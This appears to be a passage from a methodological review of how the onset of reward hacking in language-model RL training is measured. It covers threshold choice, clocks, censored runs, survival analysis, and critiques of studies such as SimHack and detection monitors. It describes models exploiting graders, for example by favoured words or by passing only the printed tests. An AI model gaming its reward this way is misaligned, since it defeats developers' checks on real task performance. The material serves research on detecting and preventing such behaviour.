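The reported step also depends on the evaluation schedule. If the researchers evaluated only every 20 steps, starting at step 0, the "over 2%" rule would still give step 60 and the 50% rule would still give step 100. Starting at step 10 would move these to steps 70 and 110. The step given by the 0.05 rise would instead move earlier, from 80 to 70.

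Deng and colleagues trained ten runs of each of eight recipes, repeatedly split each ten into two groups of five, and used the median onset of one group to predict that of the other. The average error, which reflects chance differences between runs of the same recipe, was 23.5%, or about 24 steps for an onset near step 100. Changing the threshold from 2% to 50% moves the onset of the invented run by more than this average error.

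### The gap depends on how fast exploitation grows

If the log-odds of the exploit rate rise by a constant k per step, the exploit rate follows a logistic curve,

H(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₅₀))),

where t₅₀ is the step at which it reaches 50%. The odds H/(1 − H) are then e^(k(t − t₅₀)). At a rate of 2% the odds are 1 to 49, so

t₅₀ − t₂ = ln(49)/k ≈ 3.9/k,

where t₂ is the step at which the rate reaches 2%. In the invented run, k is about 0.1 once growth begins. The formula predicts a gap of 39 steps, and the evaluations at 10-step intervals show 40.

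The gap is inversely proportional to k, so changing the threshold moves the date further in a slower run. In Wang and colleagues' HealthBench run with favoured words, the planted feature reached 20% prevalence at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. Both intervals give a k of about 0.1. Their VerInstruct format run took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, which gives a k of only about 0.004. At that rate, going from 2% to 50% would take about 1,000 steps, longer than the run lasted.

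Different growth rates can also reverse the order of two runs. Suppose run A reaches 50% at step 200 with k = 0.02, and run B reaches 50% at step 180 with k = 0.1.

| Threshold | Onset in run A | Onset in run B | Earlier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 141 | A |
| 10% | 90 | 158 | A |
| 25% | 145 | 169 | A |
| 50% | 200 | 180 | B |
| 75% | 255 | 191 | B |

The curves cross at step 175, when both rates are about 38%. Run A reaches any threshold below 38% first, and run B reaches any threshold above it first. At a 2% threshold, A leads by 136 steps, which is too large a gap for noise to have reversed the order.

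The early date for run A depends heavily on the baseline, because its exploit rate is already 1.8% at step 0, just below the 2% threshold. Requiring a rise of 2 percentage points from the starting rate moves the onset from step 5 to step 38. Run B's curve, by contrast, implies a starting rate of about 1 in 66 million, far too low for training to sample and reinforce the exploit. A real run with such a late, steep rise would probably stay near zero until a chance exploit started the growth, and the logistic curve would describe only the growth after that.

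*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports that the model became able to explain exploits at step 103, about 60 steps before sustained hacking at the 25% threshold (step 164). The same calculation gives an estimate of how much this lead depends on the threshold. The exploit rate was about 40% at step 180. If it grew logistically, k was about 0.043 and the rate passed 2% near step 100. But the rate levelled off near 65%, and a logistic curve with that ceiling passes 2% near step 113. A 2% threshold would therefore reduce the lead to about 10 steps or eliminate it. This is a rough extrapolation from two points on an averaged curve, but it suggests that most of the lead comes from the choice of 25%. The model's other two abilities appeared earlier and would still come well before hacking.

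### Twelve threshold pairs on the same runs

Wang and colleagues measured this sensitivity on real training runs by applying their joint rule with 12 threshold pairs. The pairs combine reward gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with prevalences of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% among high-scoring outputs. The reference onset is the most common date across the pairs, or the earliest if several tie.

| Run | Reference onset | Earliest and latest onset | Width |
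|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, favoured words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |
| VerInstruct, favoured words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |

A wide interval means the run spent a long time between the lowest and highest thresholds. Wang and colleagues give different explanations for the two widest intervals. In the format run, the model moved gradually from an occasional three-part structure to rigid templates. In the VerInstruct run with favoured words, ordinary use of those words could have crossed a low threshold. A reader can use the curve or the transcripts to tell slow growth from a high background rate, but can't do so from the width alone.

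These intervals cover only a limited range of thresholds. They are not confidence intervals, because they don't account for sampling error or variation between runs. With logistic growth, a rise from 15% to 30% takes less than a quarter as long as a rise from 2% to 50%, so a run with a narrow interval in the table could still reach 2% and 50% dozens of steps apart.

The reference onset is also the earliest of the 12 dates in five of the six runs, and one step after the earliest in the other. The tie-break may explain this. If the prevalence condition is always met by the time the gap is large enough, the 12 pairs give three dates that occur four times each, and the tie-break picks the earliest. A median would have given later dates in some of these runs.

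The size of the planted bonus can also affect the measured onset. With a bonus of 1.0, a gap of 0.08 means that 8% of outputs have the feature. The same gap requires 16% with a bonus of 0.5 and 27% with a bonus of 0.3. If Wang and colleagues used the same gaps for every bonus size, a larger bonus would make the measured onset earlier even if the model behaved identically. Results from two of their environments, each tested with three bonus sizes, suggest that this may have happened in one of them.

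| Run | Bonus | Reference onset | Feature reaches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, format | 0.3 | 316 | 171 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.5 | 301 | 171 |
| VerInstruct, format | 1.0 | 262 | 169 |
| HealthBench, favoured words | 0.3 | 133 | 139 |
| HealthBench, favoured words | 0.5 | 91 | 93 |
| HealthBench, favoured words | 1.0 | 70 | 80 |

In the format runs, the onset came 54 steps earlier with the largest bonus than with the smallest, but the feature reached 20%, and later 30%, at almost the same steps with either bonus. The earlier onset may therefore come largely from the rule used to define it. In the runs with favoured words, both dates came about 60 steps earlier, so the larger bonus did make the model adopt the words sooner.

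The order of the six main runs is more robust than their dates. None of the intervals overlap, so the order stays the same even if each run uses a different threshold pair. One of the study's main findings depends on this order, namely that features appearing more often in good answers than in poor ones early in training tend to have earlier onsets. Wang and colleagues measure a feature's association with good answers using an odds ratio over the first 60 steps. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between this ratio and the onset is −0.83 under all 12 threshold pairs, because the order never changes. With only six runs, the finding is still tentative.

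Scoring the onset detectors against the intervals instead of the reference onsets can change which detector has the smaller error on a run. On the format run, the detection agent's date was 82 steps from the reference onset but inside the interval, so its interval error is zero. The fixed monitor's date was 18 steps before the reference onset, which is also the start of the interval, so its error is 18 steps by either measure. The monitor therefore does better than the agent against the reference onset but worse against the interval. Over all six runs, however, the two versions of the agent and the four of Claude Code rank in the same order by either measure.

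### A stricter rule also leaves more runs without an onset

If the invented run had ended after the evaluation at step 90, the 50% rule would give no onset. Neither would the rule requiring 25% at two evaluations, because only one evaluation had reached 25%. "Over 2%" would still give step 60 and the rise of 0.05 would still give step 70, but the single-break fit would give step 80 instead of 90. The run would therefore count as an observed onset under a low threshold, but under a high one it would be right-censored, meaning that any onset lies after the last step observed.

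The extra format runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 also have an onset under some threshold pairs but not others. Wang and colleagues give the latest onset for these runs only as "360+", so at least one pair had apparently not been met by step 360.

In Lyu and colleagues' study, a stricter rule cut the number of onsets in the 24 core runs from 12 to 9. Each onset belongs to one loophole in one run, so a run can have several. The table also shows how well two scores, calculated before training, separated exploited loopholes from unexploited ones, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen exploited loophole scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. The first score, exposure, is how often the model produces a string multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. The second is the judge's acceptance rate alone.

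| Minimum rise | Evaluations required | Onsets | Exposure | Acceptance rate alone | Lead of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1 | 12 | 0.983 | 0.941 | 0.041 |
| 0.025 | 2 | 10 | 0.978 | 0.940 | 0.038 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 10 | 0.978 | 0.940 | 0.038 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 9 | 0.974 | 0.937 | 0.037 |
| 0.10 | 1 or 2 | 9 | 0.974 | 0.937 | 0.037 |

Exposure's lead hardly changes. The loosest rule adds a third more onsets, but this changes the label of only 3 of the 336 loophole-run pairs (14 loopholes in each of 24 runs). The added onsets also had high exposure, as the slightly higher values in the first row show. Real exploits would be expected to have high exposure, but chance rises probably would too, because a string that gets past the judge more often has more room to fluctuate. The agreement therefore doesn't settle whether the added onsets were real.

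In a stronger check that used no threshold, Lyu and colleagues correlated each score with the largest rise in the exploit rate, whether or not that rise would have counted as an onset. The correlation was 0.555 for exposure and 0.467 for the acceptance rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.033 to 0.141 for the difference. The choice of evaluation problems also made little difference. On the hard problems, each evaluation of 200 outputs included 28 from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. Applying the rule to those 28 alone recovered 13 of the 14 onsets in the main experiment, each within 10 steps of the date obtained from the other 172.

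Changing the measure of the model's tendency to produce each string did overturn the comparison. Replacing frequency with average likelihood per token, which favours short and repetitive strings, lowered the value for exposure from 0.974 to 0.543. The result was therefore far more sensitive to the definition of the predictor than to the onset rule.

An analysis of onset times is more sensitive to the definition than this comparison is. The 9 onsets under the strict rule occurred in 7 of the 24 runs, which leaves 17 censored. The loosest rule adds 3 onsets, which could all be in those 7 runs or in up to 3 others, so it leaves between 14 and 17 runs censored. Each run that changes status replaces a censored time with an observed one, which can shift an estimated median even if the other dates stay the same.

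### Steps, outputs and compute as clocks

The unit of time can also change which recipe appears to hack first, because the amount of work in a training step can vary widely. Deng and colleagues varied the number of outputs per step from 128 to 1,024 and found that sampling more outputs per prompt can make hacking start at an earlier step.

In the invented comparison below, each recipe uses 16 prompts per step. A step takes one minute for the update plus one minute for every 256 outputs.

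| Outputs per prompt | Onset in steps | Outputs sampled by then | Minutes of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 120 | 30,720 | 240 |
| 32 | 70 | 35,840 | 210 |
| 64 | 50 | 51,200 | 250 |

The recipe with 64 outputs per prompt hacks first when onset is measured in steps, the one with 16 when it is measured in outputs, and the one with 32 when it is measured in compute. All three results are correct, and which unit to use depends on the question. Counting outputs helps to test whether larger groups speed up hacking only by giving the model more chances to find the exploit. If the onset came after a fixed number of outputs, four times as many outputs per step would cut the onset step from 120 to 30. In the table it falls only to 50, so each output contributes less to the onset in the recipe with larger groups. A developer with a fixed budget will usually care more about compute.

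When models differ in size, measuring in compute instead of steps can also change which one hacked first. The totals that Deng and colleagues report give an average of about 0.056 GPU-hours per step for their 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.25 for their 4-billion-parameter model. If the larger model hacked at step 60 and the smaller at step 200, the larger would be first in steps but second in compute, at 15 GPU-hours compared with about 11 for the smaller.

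Exploitation can change how long a step takes. The 300-step runs of Lyu and colleagues finished in 2.7 hours when an exploit took over, because the exploit's answers were short, and in 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise. If every run stopped after 2.7 hours, a run without an exploit would reach only about step 116 to 147. A limit in hours would therefore stop clean runs at an earlier step than hacked ones and leave fewer steps in which to see whether they hack later.

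Even steps that use the same amount of compute can change the model by different amounts. Deng and colleagues lower the learning rate along a cosine curve, so later updates are smaller. If the decline spans the whole run, then at step 150 the learning rate is about 15% of its peak in a 200-step run but 69% in a 400-step run (ignoring the short warm-up). Planning a longer run can therefore make the onset earlier, even if nothing else in the recipe changes. Measuring onset by the sum of the learning rate over steps, instead of by the step count, adjusts for this. Their simulator does something similar by scaling each simulated update with the learning rate.

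Comparisons between prompt orders are often clearest when time is measured by the number of prompts the model has seen. With 992 problems, one pass takes 62 steps at 16 problems per step and 124 steps at 8 per step, so step 62 would fall at the end of the order in the first run and halfway through it in the second.

### Which conclusions survive

If one run's exploit rate is at least as high as another's at every step, that run reaches each threshold no later than the other, so changing the threshold can't reverse their order. If the curves cross, as those of runs A and B do, thresholds below and above the crossing can give opposite orders. Plotting the curves together is therefore a better test of a comparison than trying two or three thresholds. The comparison also needs a plot for each clock that matters to the question, because changing the clock stretches the curves by different amounts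 and can make them cross.

Changing the onset threshold affects the size of a delay more than its direction. The four prompt orderings that Deng and colleagues selected delayed the 50% onset by an average of 96.6%. Suppose the ordinary onset is step 100 and the delayed one is step 197. If k is 0.1 in both runs, the 2% onsets are steps 61 and 158. The delay is still 97 steps, but that is now 159% of the ordinary onset step instead of 97%. If instead both runs start at an exploit rate of 1% and the new ordering only slows growth, the 2% onset is still delayed by 97%, but that is only 15 steps.

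If training continues for long enough, changing the definition of onset often doesn't change whether a run counts as having hacked. Wong and colleagues train until hacking has fully developed in the runs where it occurs, so most thresholds would classify those runs the same way. The exception is a threshold above the exploit rate at which a run settles. For example, a run that settles at 65% has an onset under a 50% threshold but not under a 70% threshold.

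When two measures use different scales, as the exploit rate and a model's ability to explain exploits do, the order in which they appear to rise can depend on the thresholds chosen. If the ability seems to come first, raising the threshold for hacking lengthens its lead, and raising the threshold for the ability shortens it. A claim that the ability came first is convincing only if the lead remains with a low threshold for hacking and a high one for the ability.

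The step number is the least robust result. It is much more useful if the report also gives the steps at which the exploit rate reached several levels. For the run at the start of this section, the rate first reached 2% at step 60, 10% at step 80 and 50% at step 100. A reader can use these three steps to estimate the growth rate and to compare the run with a study that used a different threshold.

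## Runs that end without an exploit

A run that reaches its last step without an onset is like a patient in a cancer study who has not relapsed or died when follow-up ends. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues explain in *Survival Analysis Part I* (2003) that such cases need special methods, known as survival analysis.

Suppose a team trains ten runs of one recipe for up to 300 steps each. Six have onsets, at steps 60, 90, 120, 150, 210 and 260, and the other four reach step 300 without one. The team has four options, each suited to some questions: leave the four out, record 300 as their onset, report only that six of the ten runs exploited the grader, or treat the four as right-censored.

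### Leaving the runs out

The six observed onsets average 148. Leaving out the other four runs makes sense if the question concerns only runs that hacked, such as how fast hacking grows after its onset. Similarly, Wang and colleagues score their detectors on six runs with an onset, because a detector's distance from the reference onset can be computed only for runs that have one.

The average of 148 is too early an estimate of when the recipe starts to produce hacking, because the team left out the runs that went longest without hacking. Leaving these runs out can even make a recipe that prevents hacking in some runs appear to bring it forward. If a change to the recipe prevented hacking in the runs with onsets at 210 and 260 and didn't affect the others, the average would fall from 148 to 105.

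Sometimes a set of runs has no onset times to average. In their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues did 12 training runs on easy problems, starting from models fine-tuned on examples of the exploits, and none had an onset within 300 steps.

### Recording the budget as the onset

If the team enters 300 for each of the four runs, the average is (60 + 90 + 120 + 150 + 210 + 260 + 4 · 300) / 10, or 209. This keeps every run in the analysis and needs no special software. When all runs have the same budget and last to the end, this average is the restricted mean to step 300, which is the average number of onset-free steps among the first 300. A developer who always trains for 300 steps may want this number.

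The mean onset depends on when the four runs would have hacked, so that figure is not the mean onset. The mean would be 249 if all four would have hacked at step 400, and 489 if they would have hacked at step 1,000. If even one of them would never hack, there is no mean onset. *Censoring in Clinical Trials* (Prinja, Gupta and Verma, 2010) notes that censoring in general rules out the routine ways of averaging survival times.

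The restricted mean also rises with the horizon. The table shows what the team would have reported about the same ten runs with shorter budgets.

| Budget | Onsets observed | Average without the other runs | Average with the budget recorded | Share with an onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 75 | 95 | 20% |
| 200 | 4 | 105 | 162 | 40% |
| 300 | 6 | 148 | 209 | 60% |

The last two rows describe identical runs with different budgets. Someone who overlooked the budgets would conclude that hacking came 29% later in the second set (209 compared with 162). Two recipes therefore need to be compared over the same number of steps. If one has a budget of 200 steps and the other 300, the team can ignore everything after step 200 in both.

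Medians are affected less because they depend on the order of the values. If more than half of the runs have an onset, the median is the same whether the team enters 300 or 3,000 for the rest.

### Reporting only the share that exploited

The team could also report that 60% of runs exploited the grader, without giving times. This works well when the question is whether an intervention prevents hacking and the runs are long enough to show it. Wong and colleagues trained ten runs per condition, each with a different seed that shuffled the training data. The runs lasted 400 steps in the coding and medical environments and 200 in a biography-writing environment. Reporting the share of runs that hacked suited their study because they wanted to suppress hacking, not just delay it.

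A simple test can compare such shares without using onset times. Lyu and colleagues had 12 pairs of runs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs, only the run on hard problems had an onset, and the reverse never happened. If difficulty made no difference, each of the seven pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance that all seven would agree is 2 · 0.5⁷, or 0.016.

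The share of runs that exploit does not measure when exploitation starts. It would be 60% whether the six onsets came near step 60 or near step 260. With only ten runs, its 95% confidence interval is also wide, at about 31% to 83%.

Runs without an exploit can also end in different states. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of how to detect reward hacking in code generation, lists how ten seeds ended under each of two values of a training setting. Under the first value, seven runs ended in hacking, two had collapsed and one was honest. Under the second, two ended in hacking, one had collapsed and seven were honest. Hacking runs under the first value make up 70% of all runs but 88% of those that did not collapse. The end state also cannot show whether a collapsed run had hacked earlier, as the run that Golechha and colleagues describe had.

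The runs labelled "honest" in that study were all free of hacking, but they differed in how well they learned the task. The one honest run under the first value passed the full tests 0% of the time, while the seven under the other value passed them 23% to 45% of the time.

### Building the Kaplan–Meier curve

Treating the four runs as right-censored uses exactly what the team knows about them, which is that they had no onset through step 300. The usual tool for such data is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. They wrote of "death", but the term can stand for any event, as *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* explains. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies the estimator to the number of attack strategies that testers try before one succeeds against an AI agent. Its fixed maximum number of strategies corresponds to the training budget.

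Let dₖ be the number of runs with an onset at step k, and let nₖ be the number of runs still under observation and without an onset just before step k. The estimated share of runs without an onset after step t is

S(t) = ∏ (k ≤ t) (1 − dₖ/nₖ).

The fraction dₖ/nₖ estimates the hazard, the chance that a run with no earlier onset has one at step k. Each factor is therefore the estimated chance that such a run has no onset at step k, and the product estimates the chance that a run has no onset up to step t.

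| Onset step | Runs without an onset just before | Factor | Curve after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 90 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.8 |
| 120 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.7 |
| 150 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.6 |
| 210 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.5 |
| 260 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.4 |

The curve stays at 0.4 from step 260 until it ends at step 300. Every run lasted for the whole budget or until its onset, so the curve at each step equals the fraction of runs that have not yet had an onset.

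The median onset is usually defined as the first step at which the curve is at or below 0.5, which is step 210 here. The curve stays at exactly 0.5 until step 260, and any step in that stretch divides the runs in half. Some software reports the midpoint of the stretch, 235, which is also the ordinary median of the ten recorded values. The choice of software alone can therefore change the reported median by 25 steps. If the curve never falls to 0.5, as would happen with a budget of 200, we can say only that the median lies beyond the budget.

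The area under the curve up to step 300 gives the restricted mean:

60 · 1 + 30 · 0.9 + 30 · 0.8 + 30 · 0.7 + 60 · 0.6 + 50 · 0.5 + 40 · 0.4 = 209.

One curve thus contains the share, the median and the restricted mean, and a reader can take the restricted mean at any earlier horizon.

*Helpful to a Fault* also gives a standard formula for the uncertainty. It works with θ = ln(−ln S), because a confidence interval for θ always converts to an interval for S between 0 and 1. The standard error of θ is

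√(Σ dₖ / (nₖ(nₖ − dₖ))) / |ln S|.

At step 300 the sum is 0.15 and the standard error is 0.42, so the 95% interval for the share of runs without an onset is 12% to 67%. For the median, the same formula gives a lower limit at step 60 and no upper limit within the budget, so ten runs are too few to estimate the median with any confidence.

### When one run stops early

Suppose that a machine failure stops one of the four clean runs at step 100. If the team still enters the full budget of 300 for this run, it claims 200 clean steps that nobody observed, and the average stays at 209. If the team enters 100, it treats the failure as an onset, and the average falls to 189. Leaving the run out gives an average of 199 but ignores its 100 clean steps.

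The Kaplan–Meier estimator includes the run in the count until step 100 and then removes it.

| Onset step | Runs without an onset just before | Factor | Curve after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 120 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.69 |
| 150 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.57 |
| 210 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.46 |
| 260 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.34 |

The restricted mean is now 202. Using this estimator amounts to assuming that the stopped run would have continued like the seven runs that were still without an onset at step 100. Those seven averaged 234 onset-free steps within the first 300, and entering 234 for the stopped run also gives 202. The estimated share of runs with an onset by step 300 is 66%, compared with crude shares of 60% if the team counts the stopped run as clean and 67% if it leaves the run out.

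Real collections contain runs of unequal length. In the second environment of Deng and colleagues, where the model can pass by satisfying only the tests printed in the prompt, runs lasted up to 400 steps. The larger model's ten runs total 4,000 steps, but the smaller model's ten total 3,602, so at least one of the smaller model's runs ended early.

The estimator depends on the assumption that the reason for stopping is unrelated to how close the run was to an onset. A machine failure or a budget fixed in advance probably satisfies this assumption. The assumption fails if a developer stopped the run at step 100 because exploits were becoming more common. If that run would have had its onset at step 110, the restricted mean would be 190, and the estimate of 202 would make the recipe look safer than it is.

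*An Introduction to Survival Statistics* lists three common reasons for an incomplete observation: researchers lose contact with a participant, another variable affects the event, or too little time has passed. In training, a machine failure corresponds to lost contact, and reaching the end of the budget corresponds to too little time. A collapse is an example of another variable affecting the event, because a model that earns almost no reward is also not exploiting the grader. It is therefore doubtful to assume that, after a collapse, the model could still have started exploiting the grader at the usual rate.

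### Onsets before the first step and between evaluations

An onset is left-censored if researchers know only that it came before their first observation. For example, Prime Intellect's hidden word "whisper" was already above a 50% threshold before training, so by that rule exploitation had begun at some unknown point in the model's earlier training.

How to record a run that is already hacking at step 0 depends on the question. If the team wants to know what share of its runs are free of hacking at each step, the run counts as an onset at step 0. Adding one such run to the ten above would start the curve at 10/11, or 0.91. If the team wants to know how long a clean model stays clean, the run does not belong in the sample. Lyu and colleagues largely avoid the problem by measuring the rise in hacking from step 0, which redefines the onset as a change during training.

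Left-censoring can also result from a late first evaluation. If the first evaluation is at step 50 and already shows a high exploit rate, the team can't tell whether the model learned the exploit in the first 50 steps or had it from the start. Evaluating the model before training distinguishes the two.

An onset is interval-censored if researchers know only that it lies between two evaluations. Lyu and colleagues evaluate every ten steps, so an onset reported at step 60 could lie between steps 51 and 60. They require a second evaluation to confirm a rise, so the last onset they can report is at step 290, even though the budget is 300 steps.

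Dating each onset to the first evaluation that shows the exploit makes every onset late, by half the evaluation interval on average. This hardly matters with ten-step intervals. But if the team in the ten-run example had evaluated every 50 steps, it would have recorded the six onsets at 100, 100, 150, 150, 250 and 300. The restricted mean would have been 225 instead of 209, while using the midpoint of each interval would have given 210.

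Midpoints are less reliable when the intervals are long or differ between runs, for example because some checkpoints are missing. Bruce Turnbull's 1976 estimator uses the intervals directly. It can handle, for example, four runs with onsets in the intervals 40–80, 60–90, 70–120 and 100–150, and a fifth run with no onset by step 300.

The method first finds the shortest stretches in which the intervals overlap, which are 70–80 and 100–120. The time after step 300 forms a third stretch. The method gives each stretch the same probability, then assigns every run to the stretches its interval contains. The 40–80 and 60–90 runs go entirely to 70–80, and the 100–150 run goes entirely to 100–120. The 70–120 run's interval contains both stretches, so the method splits that run between them in proportion to their current probabilities. Averaging over the five runs gives new probabilities of 0.5, 0.3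 and 0.2.

The method repeats the assignment with these probabilities until they stop changing, at 0.53, 0.27 and 0.20. The estimated curve falls from 1 to 0.47 between steps 70 and 80, stays level until step 100, and falls to 0.20 by step 120. The data do not determine how the curve falls within either interval. If all runs are evaluated at the same steps and any run that stops early stops at one of them, the estimate matches the Kaplan–Meier curve at those steps.

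### SimHack and the runs set to the horizon

If fewer than half of a run's outputs are hacks at every step, Deng and colleagues set its onset to T, the last step in the training budget. This choice affects the test of their simulator, SimHack, which predicts the distribution of onset steps under a recipe before anyone trains with it.

SimHack was built partly because the starting model's hacking rate poorly predicted when hacking would begin in training. A model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach a 50% hacking rate. The same starting model could also reach that rate at very different steps when the order of the prompts, the number of outputs or the learning rate changed.

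For each training prompt, SimHack stores the probabilities that an output is correct, a hack or something else, which it estimates by sampling the model before training. At every simulated step, it uses these probabilities to draw outcomes for the prompts the recipe specifies, without simulating the network. It then compares the rewards within each group, as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities.

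The update works on log-ratios, such as the logarithm of the probability of a hack divided by the probability of "something else". Let Δ be how far such a log-ratio has moved since the start of training. Leaving out a term that smooths successive updates, the rule is

Δ (next step) = Δ + η(A · Δ + b),

where η follows the learning rate, and A and b depend on the outcomes in the batch. A strengthens or weakens the movement that has already happened. The additive term b lets a rewarded hack on one prompt make hacking more likely on others. SimHack learns how A and b depend on the outcomes from the step-by-step records of real runs.

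The 325 runs in the collection cover 33 recipes and used about 9,000 GPU-hours. For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model under a single recipe. They then predicted when the 4-billion-parameter model would start exploiting the grader under eight other recipes, simulating 100 runs for each. The ten small runs used about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model, which used about 49 each.

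The comparison is the forecast from real runs described earlier, which uses the median onset of five runs to predict the median onset of the other five. The table gives the average error over 100 random splits, as a percentage of the actual median of the other five.

| Recipe | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
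| Random order 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 outputs per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 outputs per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The right-hand column is the study's best evidence on how much repeated runs of one recipe differ. With the most-hacked prompts last, the medians of two groups of five runs differed by 44.5% on average, although the starting model, prompt order and settings were the same. With the easiest prompts first, they differed by only 8.8%. The figure for the ten invented runs would be about 54%, so they are somewhat more scattered than the runs of any of these recipes.

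Part of SimHack's lead comes from the design of the test. When ten runs are split into two groups of five, the group medians always fall on opposite sides of the median of all ten, so the gap between them includes both groups' chance deviations. A forecast at the overall median would have about half the error, or roughly 12%. SimHack's 11.3% error is therefore about as low as if it had forecast the median of the ten real onsets, which is impressive for a simulator fitted to a smaller model.

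The zeros in the top row probably come from runs without an onset. In all 100 splits, the two groups of five had exactly the same median, and SimHack predicted it exactly. That is very unlikely if the onsets varied as they did elsewhere, but it would follow if most of the real and simulated runs reached the last step without an onset and so received the value T. The errors for the 20th percentile of the onsets, which reflects the earlier runs, are also zero for both methods, which suggests that nearly all ten real runs had no onset. This recipe also had a lower learning rate than the other seven (3 × 10⁻⁵ rather than 7 × 10⁻⁵), which would slow any change in behaviour. Deng and colleagues do not say that these runs had no onset, so this is an inference.

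If this is right, SimHack correctly predicted that hacking would not become dominant within the budget. But the zero error does not measure how well SimHack predicts the onset step, and a longer budget might have revealed an error. Over the other seven recipes, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for five real runs. Excluding this recipe raises both averages by the same proportion, so SimHack's relative advantage does not change.

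The ranking of the recipes depends more on the row for the recipe without onsets. The rank correlation between predicted and observed medians was 0.85 for SimHack and 0.67 for five real runs. If that recipe was always last in both the predicted and observed orders, removing it would lower the correlations to about 0.78 and 0.50.

Setting the onset to T distorts the median only slightly when most runs hack, and the 20th percentile even less. Deng and colleagues score predictions of this percentile with a loss that penalises overestimates four times as heavily as underestimates, because predicting too late an onset could lead a developer to train for too long. SimHack's average loss was only slightly lower than that of the five real runs (7.9% compared with 8.3%), and the real runs did better on three of the seven informative recipes.

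The same convention could make a delay look too short. If the median for any of the prompt orderings SimHack selected was at the horizon, the real average delay was greater than the reported 96.6%.

### The two settings missing from CHERRL's onset table

Wang and colleagues found no onset in two of their eight settings and left both out of their onset table. In these settings, the friendly tone on VerInstruct and the rigid format on HealthBench, the proxy and clean rewards stayed close throughout training. They suggest that these features were too rare in their domains for the model to discover them in time, and that it might have hacked the reward in a much longer run.

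Leaving out the two settings without an onset is reasonable for testing detectors, but not for explaining why some onsets come later than others. The finding that hacking starts later when a feature is less associated with good answers is based on the other six runs, where the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset was −0.83. Hacking was hardest to start in the two omitted settings, so they bear directly on this finding, but Wang and colleagues do not report odds ratios for them.

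The possible effect is large. If both runs lasted beyond step 478, the latest onset in the table, they would tie for the latest rank. The correlation would then strengthen to −0.92 if their odds ratios were the two lowest of the eight. If they were the two highest, it would be +0.23, and the association would disappear.

Another measure counts only pairs of runs whose order is known. Among the six runs, 13 of the 15 pairs fit the claim, meaning that the run with the lower odds ratio started hacking later. Adding the two censored runs makes 28 pairs, of which 27 are usable, because the order of the two censored runs is unknown. Between 13 and 25 of those 27 pairs would fit the claim.

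A feature's rarity is not enough to determine where in this range the answer lies, because a rare feature can still appear mostly in good answers and so have a high odds ratio. The training logs from the first 60 steps would be enough to calculate the two missing ratios, if the features appeared often enough for a stable estimate.

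## Comparing training recipes and competing loopholes

Suppose the ten invented runs above used recipe A, and the team also trains ten runs with recipe B, which presents the same prompts in a different order. In three of the B runs, exploitation starts at steps 130, 200 and 280. The other seven show none by step 300. B looks safer, because 30% of its runs exploited the grader compared with 60% for A, but ten runs each may be too few to rule out luck.

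### Testing two recipes against each other

The log-rank test goes through the onsets of both recipes in order. If the recipes are equally risky, every run still without an onset is equally likely to be the next to hack. When a runs of recipe A and b runs of recipe B remain, A's expected share of the next onset is therefore a/(a + b). This is 10/20 at step 60. By step 280 it is 4/12, because only four of A's runs are left. Over all nine onsets, A's expected number E is 3.81 and its observed number O is 6. The test statistic is

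χ² = (O − E)² / Σ ab/(a + b)²,

which comes to 2.19. Two equally risky recipes would differ at least this much about 14% of the time, so these runs are weak evidence that B is safer.

The Cox model estimates the size of the difference. It gives each run the hazard

h(t) = h₀(t) · e^(βx),

where x is 0 for A and 1 for B, and h₀(t) is A's hazard, which can have any shape. The hazard ratio e^β compares the chance that a clean run under B has its onset at a given step with the same chance under A. At each onset, the software calculates how probable it was that this run would be the one to hack, out of all the runs still clean. It then picks the β that makes the whole sequence most probable. Here the hazard ratio is 0.36, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 1.46. The model can also include several variables at once, such as the learning rate and the number of outputs per prompt.

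Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025), in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, translate a hazard ratio into a probability, which is easier to picture. If the model holds, the chance that a random run under A has its onset before a random run under B is 1/(1 + e^β), where e^β is the hazard ratio. For a ratio of 0.36, the chance is about 73%.

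The Cox model in this form assumes proportional hazards, which means the hazard ratio is the same at every step. Prompt orderings are likely to break this assumption, because an ordering that puts the most hackable prompts last lowers the hazard early in the run and raises it later. *Life expectancy difference and life expectancy ratio* (Dehbi, Royston and Hackshaw, 2017) warns that the hazard ratio can mislead when survival curves cross or separate late.

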